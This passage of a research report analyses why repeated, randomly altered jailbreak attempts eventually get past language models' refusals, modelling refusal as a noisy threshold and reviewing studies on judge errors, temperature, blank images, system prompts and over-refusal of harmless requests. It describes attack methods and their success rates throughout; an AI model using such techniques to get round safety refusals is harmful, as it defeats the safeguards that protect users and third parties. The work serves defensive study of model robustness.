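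Beyer and colleagues corrected for such errors by the judge. Two people checked 400 flagged answers and confirmed 59% of those from single-answer tests. Where the judge had flagged only one of many sampled answers, they confirmed 54%. When one targeted attack on Llama 3.1 8B drew 50 answers per request, the correction lowered its success rate only from 65% to 62%, because most successful runs contained several flagged answers. The exact sizes of these corrections are doubtful, because the single-answer figures fell by about a fifth, while a 59% confirmation rate implies a fall of two fifths. The reasoning about several flagged answers also holds only if the judge's errors don't cluster on particular requests.

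In Biroli's data, failures of refusal cluster. Biroli ran a blind audit of 500 answers from the 10,000-attempt run on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and set aside 37 as unclear. An answer counted as harmful if it gave the requested content, even partly or in a degraded form.

| Verdict of the two judges | Answers in the run | Harmful, out of those labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Both flagged it | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
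| Only Granite, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Only Granite, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Only HarmBench | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Neither | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

After weighting by group size, 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of the HarmBench judge's flags were correct. Granite thus wrongly flagged almost 4% of safe answers, and the HarmBench judge about 0.06%. Even the HarmBench judge's lower error rate, if spread evenly over requests, would produce an apparent ASR of 44% at 1,000 attempts.

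Biroli had also tried to estimate Granite's false-flag rate from the success counts alone, assuming it was the same for all requests. The best fit was about 0.3%, less than a tenth of the rate the audit implies, so success counts alone evidently don't reliably show how many of the successes are real.

Nearly all of Granite's flags on the 20 hardest requests were wrong, so the apparent success rates for those requests mostly reflect Granite's errors. This includes the hardest request, which determines where the curve under Granite becomes exponential. The early break in that curve is therefore mainly due to Granite's errors.

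Judges also miss harmful answers. If three in 96 of the 3.8 million answers that neither judge flagged are harmful, that is roughly 120,000 harmful answers, compared with only about 29,000 in the flagged groups. An estimate based on three answers is very rough, but even the low end of its confidence interval, about 1%, would mean the judges missed more harmful answers than they caught. A strict judge can therefore overstate how many requests ever fail while understating how often the model fails on a typical attempt.

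### Unchanged requests under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times, without changing the wording, at a common default temperature. With a single answer per request, all three of their judging methods had given an ASR of 0%. With 100 answers, the results were as follows.

| How success was judged | ASR within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
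| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model following StrongREJECT's instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by the researchers | about 42% |

The 100% counts answers without refusal wording, and some of those were incoherent text containing words from the request. Incoherent text is neither a refusal nor a decision to comply, so the 100% isn't the figure that matters for a theory of refusal.

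The stricter judge makes the opposite error of counting a rambling attempt to comply as a refusal, because StrongREJECT's instructions treat an answer with no relevant or specific information as a refusal. The true share of requests on which refusal failed at least once probably lies between the two figures, but none of the four methods measures it.

Judging errors could also explain the 50%, since a false-flag rate of 0.7% per answer would produce it. This is unlikely, because the researchers largely agreed with the stricter judge about which successes were real, although they describe their criteria as subjective. They leave open how much of the rise from repetition is suppressed behaviour coming through and how much is odd outputs that a judge wrongly flags.

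### What remains under strict judging

Biroli answers worries about judges by arguing that the choice of judge changes the constants of the log-normal law but not its shape. The two judges labelled the same 12 million answers from the smaller Qwen model, so only the labels differed.

| Labels | Answers flagged | Mean of E | Spread of E | Requests never flagged in the separate 10,000-attempt run |
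|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 4.4% | 3.07 | 0.55 | 0 of 400 |
| HarmBench judge | 0.3% | 6.53 | 1.16 | 5 of 400 |
| Both must agree | 0.12% | 7.56 | 1.40 | 39 of 400 |

The success rate p of a typical request falls from 4.6% under Granite's labels to 0.05% when both judges must agree. E, defined as −log p, still follows a bell curve under all three sets of labels. When both judges must agree, the law's forecasts for up to 10,000 attempts have an average error of about 0.02 in the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate on each of the two Qwen models, compared with 0.10 and 0.15 for the Beta law.

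This is good evidence that the forecasting method doesn't depend on one judge. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because the law also fits Granite's flags reasonably well, and 86% of those were wrong. Perhaps Granite was flagging non-refusals that were too garbled to be harmful, in which case all three sets of labels track the same failures. Or perhaps the bell curve is so generic that it fits a judge's mistakes too. Biroli's audit recorded whether answers were harmful, not whether they were refusals, so it can't show which explanation is right. Studies that label each answer as a refusal or not, such as those on how refusals change between random seeds, measure something closer to what the theories predict.

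Refusal failed a substantial number of times even under the strictest labels. Every harmful answer is a non-refusal, so the number of answers that people confirm as harmful is a lower limit on the number of failures. About 88% of the answers that both judges flagged were harmful, which is roughly 4,500 answers in the 10,000-attempt run.

The number of requests those answers cover is less certain. Both judges flagged at least one answer for 361 of the 400 requests, an ASR of 90%. But the run also contains roughly 640 answers that both judges flagged wrongly. If these were spread at random, about 80% of the requests would have at least one.

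At 1,000 attempts, judging error matters much less. Biroli's fitted constants imply an ASR of about 46% when both judges must agree, while false flags spread evenly would produce about 15%. So most of the successes at that point are probably real, at least for this small model and this kind of noise. A person would need to read the answers for the last few per cent of requests at 10,000 attempts, where the competing scaling laws disagree most.

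## Refusal as a noisy threshold decision

To test the threshold account, one needs an exact version of it. A request's margin, m, is its average evidence for refusing minus the threshold. Suppose that on each attempt, randomness in the wording and the answer pushes the evidence up or down by an amount drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. The model refuses if the margin plus the push is above zero and complies otherwise, so the success rate of a single attempt is

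p = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below x. A request with a margin of zero gets through half the time, and one with a negative margin gets through more often than not. Strictly, p here is the rate at which refusal fails, which a judge's count of harmful answers only approximates.

The formula contains only the ratio m/s, so doubling every margin and all the noise would leave every success rate unchanged. "Near the threshold" therefore means that the margin is small relative to the noise. Requests may also differ in s, so a request that random changes disturb a lot can have the same p as a request with a smaller margin that they barely disturb.

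### How near is near?

Inverting the formula gives the margin that corresponds to any success rate.

| Successes per attempt | Margin, in noise standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.8 |

A request that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs, on average, a hundred times as many attempts as one that succeeds once in 100, but its margin is only 1.4 noise standard deviations larger. Small increases in margin greatly reduce the success rate because the tail of a bell curve falls steeply. This is how the threshold account explains a model that refuses a request 9,999 times and then answers it.

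With a margin of 3.7 standard deviations, the model refuses a request almost every time and complies only when an augmentation happens to shift the decision by an extreme amount. That is not a close decision in the everyday sense. It is fair to call a request "borderline" if it lies within one or two standard deviations of the threshold, but the word is misleading for most requests that succeed only after thousands of attempts.

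### From margins to the attack curve

The calculations in this subsection and the next are this report's own.

A model refuses a request on all N attempts if the request's margin above the refusal threshold is larger than the strongest of N random pushes towards compliance. If the noise is normally distributed, the strongest push averages about 2.5 standard deviations in 100 attempts, 3.2 in 1,000 and 3.9 in 10,000. The attack's failure rate is therefore roughly the share of requests with margins above a level that rises slowly with N.

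In the simplest case, the margins themselves follow a bell curve across requests, with mean zero and standard deviation t. Let z be the number for which Φ(−z) = 1/N. A request has p below 1/N when its margin exceeds s × z, so the share of such requests is

Φ(−(s/t) × z)

If margins vary twice as much as the noise (t = 2s), this gives:

| N | Share of requests with p below 1/N |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
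| 100 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

From 100 attempts on, each tenfold increase in N roughly halves the share, which is close to a power law. The exponent comes from the shape of the bell curve's tail. For large z, Φ(−z) is roughly e^(−z²/2), apart from a factor that changes slowly. So 1/N is roughly e^(−z²/2), and the share is roughly that quantity raised to the power s²/t², or

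N^(−s²/t²)

With t = 2s, the exponent is 0.25 in the limit. The slowly changing factor raises it to about 0.30 between 100 and 10,000 attempts. The averaging argument behind the power law implies that the failure rate falls with the same exponent, because the requests still refused after N attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/N.

A mean margin of zero is unrealistic for harmful requests, because the model would then answer half of them more often than not. A positive mean fits real data much better. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mean margin of 2.8s and a spread of 1.3s reproduce the success rates that Hughes and colleagues measured.

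| Attempts, N | Measured ASR | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34% | 34% |
| 100 | 41% | 41% |
| 500 | 57% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 78% |

The close fit is only limited evidence for the model, because the curve is smooth and the model has two adjustable constants. A log-normal distribution of p, also with two constants, comes within about two percentage points at each of these values of N. The model's fit shows that bell-curve noise and bell-curve margins can produce the observed curve, but other assumptions can too.

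If the model is right, though, the constants describe how far requests lie from the threshold. The typical request has a margin of 2.8 noise standard deviations and succeeds about once in 400 attempts. Only about 8% of requests lie within one standard deviation of the threshold, and roughly a quarter have margins above 3.7 and succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts. The threshold account can therefore hold even if most harmful requests aren't borderline, as long as the spread of their margins isn't much wider than the noise.

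### Why success counts can't identify the noise

Nothing so far justifies the assumption of bell-curve noise. Bell curves are a natural choice when many small disturbances add up, but random token choice suggests a different one. When only a refusing and a compliant opening are plausible, and the refusal scores higher by m, the compliant opening has probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m/T))

at temperature T. This is the success rate of a threshold decision with logistic noise, which has a similar shape to a bell curve in the middle but much thicker tails.

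The tails of the noise distribution matter because repeated attempts exploit rare events. At a success rate of one in 100, logistic and Gaussian noise imply similar margins of 2.5 and 2.3 noise standard deviations. At one in 10,000, the margins are 5.1 for logistic noise and 3.7 for Gaussian noise.

The shape of the noise also changes the scaling. For small p, the logistic formula gives p ≈ e^(−m/T), so −log p is proportional to the margin. If margins are normally distributed, so is −log p, which gives the log-normal law that Biroli fitted. Under that law, the exponent keeps rising with N and never converges. With normally distributed noise, −log p grows with the square of the margin, and the exponent converges to s²/t².

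Biroli's drifting exponent doesn't favour logistic noise, because bell-curve noise also produces a rising exponent when the mean margin is positive. In the fit to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the exponent rises from about 0.20 between 100 and 1,000 attempts to 0.23 between 1,000 and 10,000, and approaches a limit of about 0.6.

Biroli's constants show how large the ambiguity is. For the smaller Qwen model under the HarmBench judge, −log p had a mean of 6.53 and a spread of 1.16. If the noise is logistic, the typical request is 3.6 noise standard deviations above the threshold, with a spread of 0.64. If the noise follows a bell curve, nearly the same success rates put the typical request 3.0 standard deviations above, with a spread of about 0.36. With bell-curve noise, the exponent would approach a limit of about 8, but only at an N far beyond any experiment.

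This ambiguity exists for any continuous noise distribution that covers all values, because one can choose margins that reproduce any set of success rates between 0 and 1. If G(x) is the probability that the noise falls below x, a request with success rate p needs a margin of −G⁻¹(p). Success counts therefore can't determine the noise distribution and the margins separately. More seriously, a threshold model with unrestricted margins can fit any curve, so a good fit is not evidence that a threshold exists.

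Testing the single-threshold account requires an intervention whose effects can be compared across requests. If there is one threshold, moving it should change every request's margin by the same amount, whether the request is harmful or harmless.

### Separating the threshold from the evidence

Signal detection theory provides the measurements for such a test. Psychologists use it to study how people detect faint signals. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when language models act, describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. For refusal, the signal is a harmful request and the report is a refusal. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z the inverse of Φ. Then

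d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence of harm in harmful requests and the average in harmless ones, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A lower c means more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

For example, the open model Gemma 3 12B refused 76.9% of harmful requests and 4.5% of harmless ones in one experiment. Since z(0.769) is 0.74 and z(0.045) is −1.70, d′ is about 2.4 and c about 0.5. After a change to the input, the model refused 92.5% of the harmful requests and 15.6% of the harmless ones. Its d′ was still about 2.4, but c had fallen to −0.2. The model separated the two groups no better than before and refused more of both. Someone who looked only at the harmful requests would have mistaken this for an improvement in recognising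 harm.

The spread in these formulas mainly reflects differences between requests. An experiment that sends each request once at temperature 0 includes almost no random noise, so its d′ and c are evidence only about whether requests share a threshold, not about how noisy the decision is on any one request.

Refusal rates also don't show whether the threshold fell or the evidence for refusing rose by the same amount for every request, because both change the margins identically.

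The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for harmful and harmless requests. If it varies more for one group, moving the threshold alone will change the calculated d′. A small change in d′ is therefore weak evidence that a model's ability to distinguish the two groups has changed.

### Evidence that the threshold moves

The Gemma figures come from *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. None of the requests mentioned an image. The researchers tested 17 open models that accept images, all at temperature 0. They ran five of the models with reasoning mode both off and on, for a total of 22 settings.

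The image clearly shifted the criterion in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in 10 and looser in 7. The largest shifts were close to one standard deviation. Qwen3-VL-2B became stricter, going from refusing 40% of the harmless requests to refusing 74%. A version of LLaVA-1.5 became looser, and its refusal rate on the harmful requests fell from 62% to 29%.

In all 14 settings where the refusal rate changed clearly for both harmful and harmless requests, the two rates moved in the same direction, as expected if the same threshold applies to both. If the image had made the models worse at recognising harm, they should have refused fewer harmful requests and perhaps more harmless ones.

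The content of the image hardly mattered. Across the 22 settings, the shift from a single photograph correlated at 0.97 with the shift from the blank image. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the image's effect in 11 of the 15 clear settings scored for this comparison. Gemma was one of the exceptions, so its shift may come from the longer input rather than the image. A second judge found a clear shift in 18 settings, and in all 16 settings where both judges found one, the direction was the same.

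Zhang and colleagues also looked for where in the model the shift occurs. A transformer of this kind computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so an image placed after a request can't alter how the model processes the request itself. Refusal still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with that layout. When the researchers blocked later positions from attending to the image, the shift shrank or disappeared in four of five models.

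In one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the image changed the residual stream at the last input token. Adding the average change to 100 harmless requests without an image raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it from the same requests with an image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. A random change of equal size had no clear effect. About half of the image's effect here therefore passes through the state from which the model starts its answer. The threshold account doesn't require the effect to occur there, but it fits well with a late shift that leaves the processing of the request's words unchanged.

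System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request, have a similar effect in text models. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering. Every model had a lower c with the prompts that stressed refusing.

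At the average d′ of about 2.4, that difference corresponds to refusing 81% rather than 74% of harmful requests, and 7% rather than 4% of harmless ones. The kind of prompt explained 29% of the variance in c left over after accounting for the other factors, and 8% of the equivalent variance in d′. Clearer instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 without reliably changing d′.

The models differed greatly in both quantities, so sensitivity can vary widely even though system prompts don't change it much. One weakness of the study is that it tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. It also counted a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a non-refusal, even in reply to a harmful request. A person who checked 105 of the automatic labels on the frontier models' answers agreed with 69% of them.

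The same pattern appears outside refusal. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether signal detection theory describes language models' judgements by changing things that should bias their answers, such as a stated base rate. In the 14 comparisons where the answers had room to change, the criterion c shifted reliably every time, while the sensitivity d′ did so only three times.

Shifting the refusal threshold can greatly change how often repeated attacks succeed. With Gaussian noise, raising the threshold by half a standard deviation of the noise would increase a success rate of 1 in 400 about fourfold, and one of 1 in 10,000 more than sixfold. With logistic noise, the same shift would multiply every small success rate by about 2.5. Measuring rare successes before and after a known shift could therefore help identify the noise distribution, which a single attack curve can't do.

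### Changes that affect some requests more than others

A single shared threshold does not explain all the data. In Zhang and colleagues' study, d′ clearly fell in 8 of the 22 settings and rose in 3. The two groups moved together in every setting where both moved clearly, but in six others only one group moved clearly, sometimes because the model already refused nearly all the harmful requests and had little room to change.

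That explanation doesn't account for Pixtral 12B's results. With the blank image, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 48% to 24%, while its refusals of harmless ones stayed at about 4%. Its d′ fell by 0.75 and its criterion shifted by only 0.29, so the image mainly weakened the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

Emotional wording is another exception. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added statements of distress to requests without changing what the requests asked for. The share of harmless requests that went unanswered rose from 6% to 23% on Qwen3 8B, but only from 18% to 21% on Llama 3.1 8B. Both models refused almost all the harmful requests with or without the added emotion, so their answers alone couldn't reveal a shared shift towards refusal.

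The researchers therefore also measured how far each request's activation pointed along a refusal direction. Harmless requests moved towards refusal by 0.16 standard deviations on Llama and 0.21 on Qwen, while harmful ones moved by −0.04 and 0.01. This measurement could also be insensitive to changes in requests that already lie far on the refusing side. Taken at face value, though, the results indicate that distress raised the evidence for refusing harmless requests and did not change the threshold.

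Some preceding questions also affect responses to one kind of borderline request more than another. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, collected 60 questions that ask for a negative opinion about a class of real institutions. When a harmless factual question on the same topic came first, all nine models answered fewer of them, with an average drop of 18 percentage points. The same kind of opening question had little effect on borderline requests from public benchmarks. If the opening question had simply lowered the threshold for refusing, the models should have answered fewer requests from both sets.

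A threshold model can fit these results if context changes the evidence as well as the threshold. But if the evidence can change differently for every kind of request, the model again fits almost any result. It is testable only if it is restricted so that some changes to the input move all margins together. The blank image and system prompts nearly do this in many models, but emotional wording does not.

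### How many requests are borderline?

If harmful requests have a wide range of margins, most should get the same decision nearly every time, and a minority should flip by chance alone. *The Instability of Safety* measured that minority directly by sending 876 harmful requests, with fixed wording, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures.

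Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one of the labels refusal, partial answer and compliance. Many of these requests switched between refusal and partial answer. The average share of requests with more than one label fell from 25% to 18% when partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11% when they counted as refusals.

Some of the flips came from the judge. At temperature 0, the labels for 81 requests to Qwen 2.5 varied between seeds. For at least nine of those requests, all five answers were identical, so only the judge's verdict had changed. Restricting the analysis to answers on which two judges agreed reduced the flip rate on two models from 27% to 18%. This restriction may also have removed real flips, since judges tend to disagree about borderline answers.

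The unstable requests were concentrated in copyright. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. The figure was about 20% for misinformation and hacking and zero for self-harm. Llama 3.1 8B had only about 125 unstable requests in total, so copyright probably accounts for most of them.

This fits the threshold account, because reproducing a text is much less clearly harmful than helping with an attack, so requests for it should lie closer to the threshold. It also means the headline figure overstates how borderline ordinary harmful requests are. Hughes and colleagues left copyright requests out of their 159, so the unstable group in the seed study is largely absent from the original attack curves.

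The study also found that the requests a model complied with more often were less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. A noisy threshold would produce this pattern, but so would almost any other mechanism, because when a model refuses most requests every time, any request it sometimes answers will look unstable.

Newer commercial models have a smaller group of borderline requests. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 benchmark requests to six of them, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan then repeated each refused request outside the harmful category four times in fresh conversations, covering 4,518 model-request pairs. Only 399 pairs (9%) produced both refusals and other responses, ranging from 9 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 144 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Openly harmful requests should have larger margins than these, and so flip less often.

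Neither study could reliably detect requests that rarely succeed, which matter most for a long attack. Twenty answers have at least an even chance of including a success only if p is about 3.4% or higher, which corresponds to a margin of 1.8 noise standard deviations or less. With four answers, the limit is about one standard deviation. A request that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would nearly always count as a stable refusal in both studies. Neither study has enough answers per request to show whether the two groups found in seed studies, stable refusals and a borderline minority, are distinct populations or parts of one continuous range of margins.

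### Do different models find the same requests hard?

If the evidence for refusing mostly reflects how harmful a request is, the same requests should have large margins in different models. For each model, Hughes and colleagues ranked their 159 requests by the number of attempts each needed, with requests that never succeeded tied for last. The rankings correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models. The ranking for the model with the circuit-breaker defence correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5 with the others, so this defence appears to change which requests are hard as well as how hard they are on average.

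The numbers of attempts agreed less well across models than the rankings did. This is consistent with the threshold account, because models with different thresholds and noise levels could still share an ordering. But the correlations could also have causes other than refusal, since limited competence or a shared judge's errors could make a request look hard on every model.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, avoided much of this problem by labelling refusals instead of harmful answers. They started with 75 small base models, three trained on each of 25 sets of data, and applied the same safety training to each with two random seeds, which gave 150 models. Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. These prompts disguise harmful requests or frame them persuasively, so they are not random augmentations.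 The table shows how closely two models' non-refusal rates agreed across prompts, after a correction for having only 20 responses per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model, with different safety-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same data, with different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

The correlation of 0.779 between models with different data is consistent with the figures from Hughes and colleagues. If each model's pattern of weak points is the sum of a part that all models share and a part of its own, the shared part accounts for nearly four fifths of the variation. Much of the shared part probably reflects how well each disguise works and how harmful each request is.

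The safety-training seed and the choice of data barely affected which prompts models failed to refuse, but they did affect how often models failed. The seed accounted for 19% of the variance between models in overall non-refusal rate, and the choice of data accounted for 49%. If training moved a threshold across a mostly fixed set of margins, one would expect this combination of a stable ordering of prompts and a variable overall rate.

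The remaining differences are harder to attribute to harmfulness. Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each disguise and each request on prompts that combine one of 91 disguises with one of 300 requests. The difference between the correlation for models that share a base model and the correlation for models that share only their data then grew from 0.21 to 0.53. Part of a request's margin therefore depends on how a particular training run happened to represent a particular combination of wording and content. Such differences could come from many small, accidental contributions to a single sum of evidence, or from a detector with different blind spots in each model.

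## Which source of randomness matters

Two attempts at the same harmful request differ in two random ways. The program makes new surface changes to the text (input noise), and the model samples new tokens (sampling noise). Random augmentation could also work through a non-random effect. Scrambled or noisy text may on average give the model less evidence for refusing, whichever letters change, so altered versions would tend to start with a smaller refusal margin than the plain request.

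### More noise or a smaller margin

Under the threshold formula, a request with a margin of 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 succeeds on 0.13% of attempts. The success rate rises to 6.7% if random augmentation doubles the standard deviation of the noise, or if it leaves the noise unchanged and shifts the average by 1.5 towards compliance. Because both changes produce the same success rate, counting successes on this request can't show which one occurred, however many attempts one makes.

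Harmless requests can. Suppose a harmless request lies as far below the threshold as the harmful one lies above it.

| Condition | Harmful request answered | Harmless request refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Noise doubled | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Average shifted by 1.5 towards compliance | 6.7% | 0.0003% |

Extra noise makes the model refuse some harmless requests, while a shift towards compliance makes it refuse them even less often. However, this test can't distinguish doubled noise from scrambling that halves both margins by making harmful and harmless requests look more alike, because the refusal rates are the same. A model might also refuse garbled text because it looks suspicious.

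Neither Hughes and colleagues nor Biroli measured refusals of harmless requests under random augmentation, so the evidence on noise and shift is indirect. There is much better evidence on input noise and sampling noise.

### Repetition without changes

Hughes and colleagues sent each of their 159 requests 500 times in plain wording at temperature 1 and compared the results with 500 augmented attempts. The plain-wording figures below are approximate because they come from dividing the augmented attack success rate by the reported improvement.

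| Model | Augmented | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23% | 7% |

The paper's text gives GPT-4o the lower of the top two figures and Claude the higher, but its cost table reverses them. The table above follows the cost table, on the assumption that the improvement factors are also swapped in the text. That fits Claude's single success when the researchers asked each plain request once.

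Sampling noise alone gets some requests through, but far fewer than augmentation does. With images, 500 attempts without augmentation never drew a harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With speech, augmentation multiplied the attack success rate by 3 for GPT-4o and by 4.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

In a separate speech experiment on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the researchers held the changes constant and let only the sampling vary. The attack success rate still rose with the number of attempts, but much more slowly than when the changes varied.

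These comparisons show that altering the request matters. They don't show whether the alterations help because they differ from one another or because each one makes the model more likely to answer, although the speech experiment suggests that variation plays a large part.

A 2024 study found the effect across 17 models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2. The researchers varied the type of augmentation, model size, numerical precision, safety training and sampling temperature. They concluded that 25 random changes per request were enough to significantly improve an unskilled attacker's chances. The effect is therefore not limited to a few commercial models and does not require thousands of attempts.

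### Turning the sampling noise off

Setting the temperature to 0 removes nearly all sampling noise. Small numerical differences between runs remain, especially on commercial systems that spread the computation over many machines. Repeating a plain request at temperature 0 barely raised the jailbreak success rate on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Random augmentation still worked at temperature 0. After 10,000 attempts on text, the attack success rate was lower than at temperature 1 by 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) to 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Hughes and colleagues call the difference surprisingly small. It was larger for speech, and they suspect this is because the models filter audio before processing it, which reduces the effect of the augmentations.

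"Surprisingly small" describes the effect on Claude 3 Opus better than the effect on Gemini. Claude 3 Opus's ASR fell by 0.7 points, or about one request in 159. Gemini's fell from 50% to 22%, a level it had reached after roughly 420 attempts at temperature 1. Removing the sampling noise therefore had about the same effect on Gemini as making each attempt 24 times less likely to succeed.

With the threshold model, we can use these figures to estimate roughly how much of the noise comes from each source. If input noise and sampling noise are independent, their variances add. For a request with a margin of 3 and a total standard deviation of 1, removing a tenth of the variance lowers the success rate from 0.13% to 0.08%, and removing half lowers it to 0.001%. By this estimate, sampling noise made up about 5% of the variance for Claude 3 Opus and 40% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

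Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) also varied the target model's temperature in *The Great Pretender*, using four kinds of attack on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When they re-tested the jailbreak prompts they had found, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the ASR by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. When they varied the temperature during the search for prompts, the ASR trended mildly upward only for the largest model. Some of their comparisons used only ten prompts, where one changed result moves the ASR by ten points, so those comparisons could easily have missed a moderate effect.

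The judge's randomness had a clearer effect. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one left the ASR unchanged when the judge ran at temperature 0, but lowered it by 15 to 54 percentage points at temperature 1. For one conversational attack, it fell from 86% to 32%. In experiments that send the same request repeatedly, a noisy judge can therefore make a model's behaviour look less consistent than it is.

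### Sending a successful request again

Hughes and colleagues took the exact augmented requests that had succeeded and sent each one 100 more times at temperature 1. On average, these requests drew a harmful answer again 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. For speech, a few requests that succeeded reliably raised the average, and the median was about 2%.

| Model (text) | Success on resending, temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
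|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

The six models average 28.6% at temperature 1 and 32.8% at temperature 0, but the paper's caption for these figures gives averages of 32% and 47%. Weighting each model by the number of requests jailbroken on it gives 30% and 34%. The 30% in the paper's text is therefore sound, but the 47% in the caption looks like a mistake. On average, successful requests become only slightly more reliable at temperature 0, not much more reliable as the caption's figures suggest.

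At temperature 0, the pattern changed, and most successful requests worked either every time or not at all. Only about a third of resent requests succeeded, so the model's most likely tokens still led to a refusal for most of them. A typical successful augmentation had apparently brought the request near the refusal threshold without crossing it, and random token sampling then happened to produce a compliant answer.

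The particular random change made to a request strongly affects whether the attack succeeds. In the threshold fit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a typical request succeeds about once in 400 attempts, but an augmented version that has succeeded once succeeds again 46% of the time. Hughes and colleagues take the low reliability, 30%, as a sign that the attack exploits randomness instead of finding dependable weaknesses, but 30% is far higher than the success rate of an average attempt.

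To see how much, let pₐ be the success rate of one particular augmented version of a request, over many answers. The attack is more likely to stop on a version with a high pₐ, in proportion to pₐ. The chance that a successful version works again is therefore

r = average of pₐ² / average of pₐ

where both averages run over all the versions the program might draw. If every version had the same success rate, r would equal that rate. If each version always worked or never did, r would be 100%. When successes are rare, r is also approximately the share of the variance in outcomes, success or failure, that comes from which version the program drew. For text at temperature 1, that share is about 30%, which leaves 70% for sampling.

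Two answers to the same augmented request share their input noise but differ in their sampling noise. Near the threshold, a little sampling noise is enough to flip the result, so outcomes can vary a lot even when input noise accounts for most of the variance in the evidence. This variation is therefore compatible with the small effect of temperature. Outcomes and evidence are measured on different scales, so for a request with a margin of 3, a reliability of 30% means that input noise makes up about 82% of the variance in the evidence.

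The same calculation for individual models gives shares that can be checked against those from the temperature experiment.

| Model | Input noise's share, from reliability | From temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90% | 95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% | 60% |

The two methods use different data, and both indicate that random changes to the text are a larger source of noise than sampling, and that sampling contributes much more on Gemini than on Claude. They agree more closely than expected, given that both assume every request has the same margin and the noise follows a bell curve, and that the temperature figure for Opus depends on about one request.

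### Many answers to each random change

Biroli separated the two sources of randomness by drawing many answers to each altered request. The main runs on the two Qwen models used 400 requests, 100 random changes per request and 300 answers per change. That was enough to estimate a success rate for most altered requests instead of inferring the variation from resending the successful ones.

In the model fitted to these data, the success rate of one augmented request is

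pₐ = e^(−α − η/T)

Here α is a barrier that depends on the request but not on the random change. The second barrier, η, varies between random changes, and only η becomes easier to cross as the temperature T rises. For the smaller Qwen model, α is about 1.8 and η averages about 2.5 for a typical request. A random change with that average η succeeds 0.1% of the time at temperature 0.5, 1.4% at temperature 1 and 3.2% at temperature 1.5.

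Biroli tested this on 100 requests at five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. Of the two fitted barriers, α stayed roughly constant and η/T fell as the temperature rose, as the formula requires. When fitted to the data at temperature 1, the formula predicted results at the other four temperatures with errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a simpler formula in which temperature acts on both barriers.

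However, the formula can't hold at temperatures near zero. As T approaches zero, η/T grows without limit, so the formula predicts that attacks at temperature 0 almost never succeed. This contradicts the results on commercial models, where temperature 0 often reduced attack success only slightly. A threshold handles this limit better, because an augmented request whose evidence falls below the threshold still succeeds without sampling noise.

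The fitted constants also give the reliability of a successful random change for a typical request at temperature 1.

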